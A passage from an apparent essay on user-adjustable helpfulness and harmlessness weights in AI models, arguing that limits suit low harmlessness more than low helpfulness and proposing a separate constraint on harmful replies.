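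The case for limits is also stronger for low harmlessness than for low helpfulness. Too little harmlessness can hurt people who never chose the setting, such as the senator whose address someone wants, while too little helpfulness mainly harms the user, who can notice the refusals and move the slider. *Personalisation within bounds*, a 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues, proposes letting users adjust models within limits set by governments and organisations, which fits the case of low harmlessness.

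A minimum harmlessness weight is a poor way to enforce such limits, since a weight of 0.1 wouldn't be enough to favour refusing the address request. A separate constraint on harmful replies would be more suitable. At the harmlessness end, developers could set a minimum helpfulness weight by default, label the control honestly and let users switch the minimum off if they want all the weight on harmlessness.
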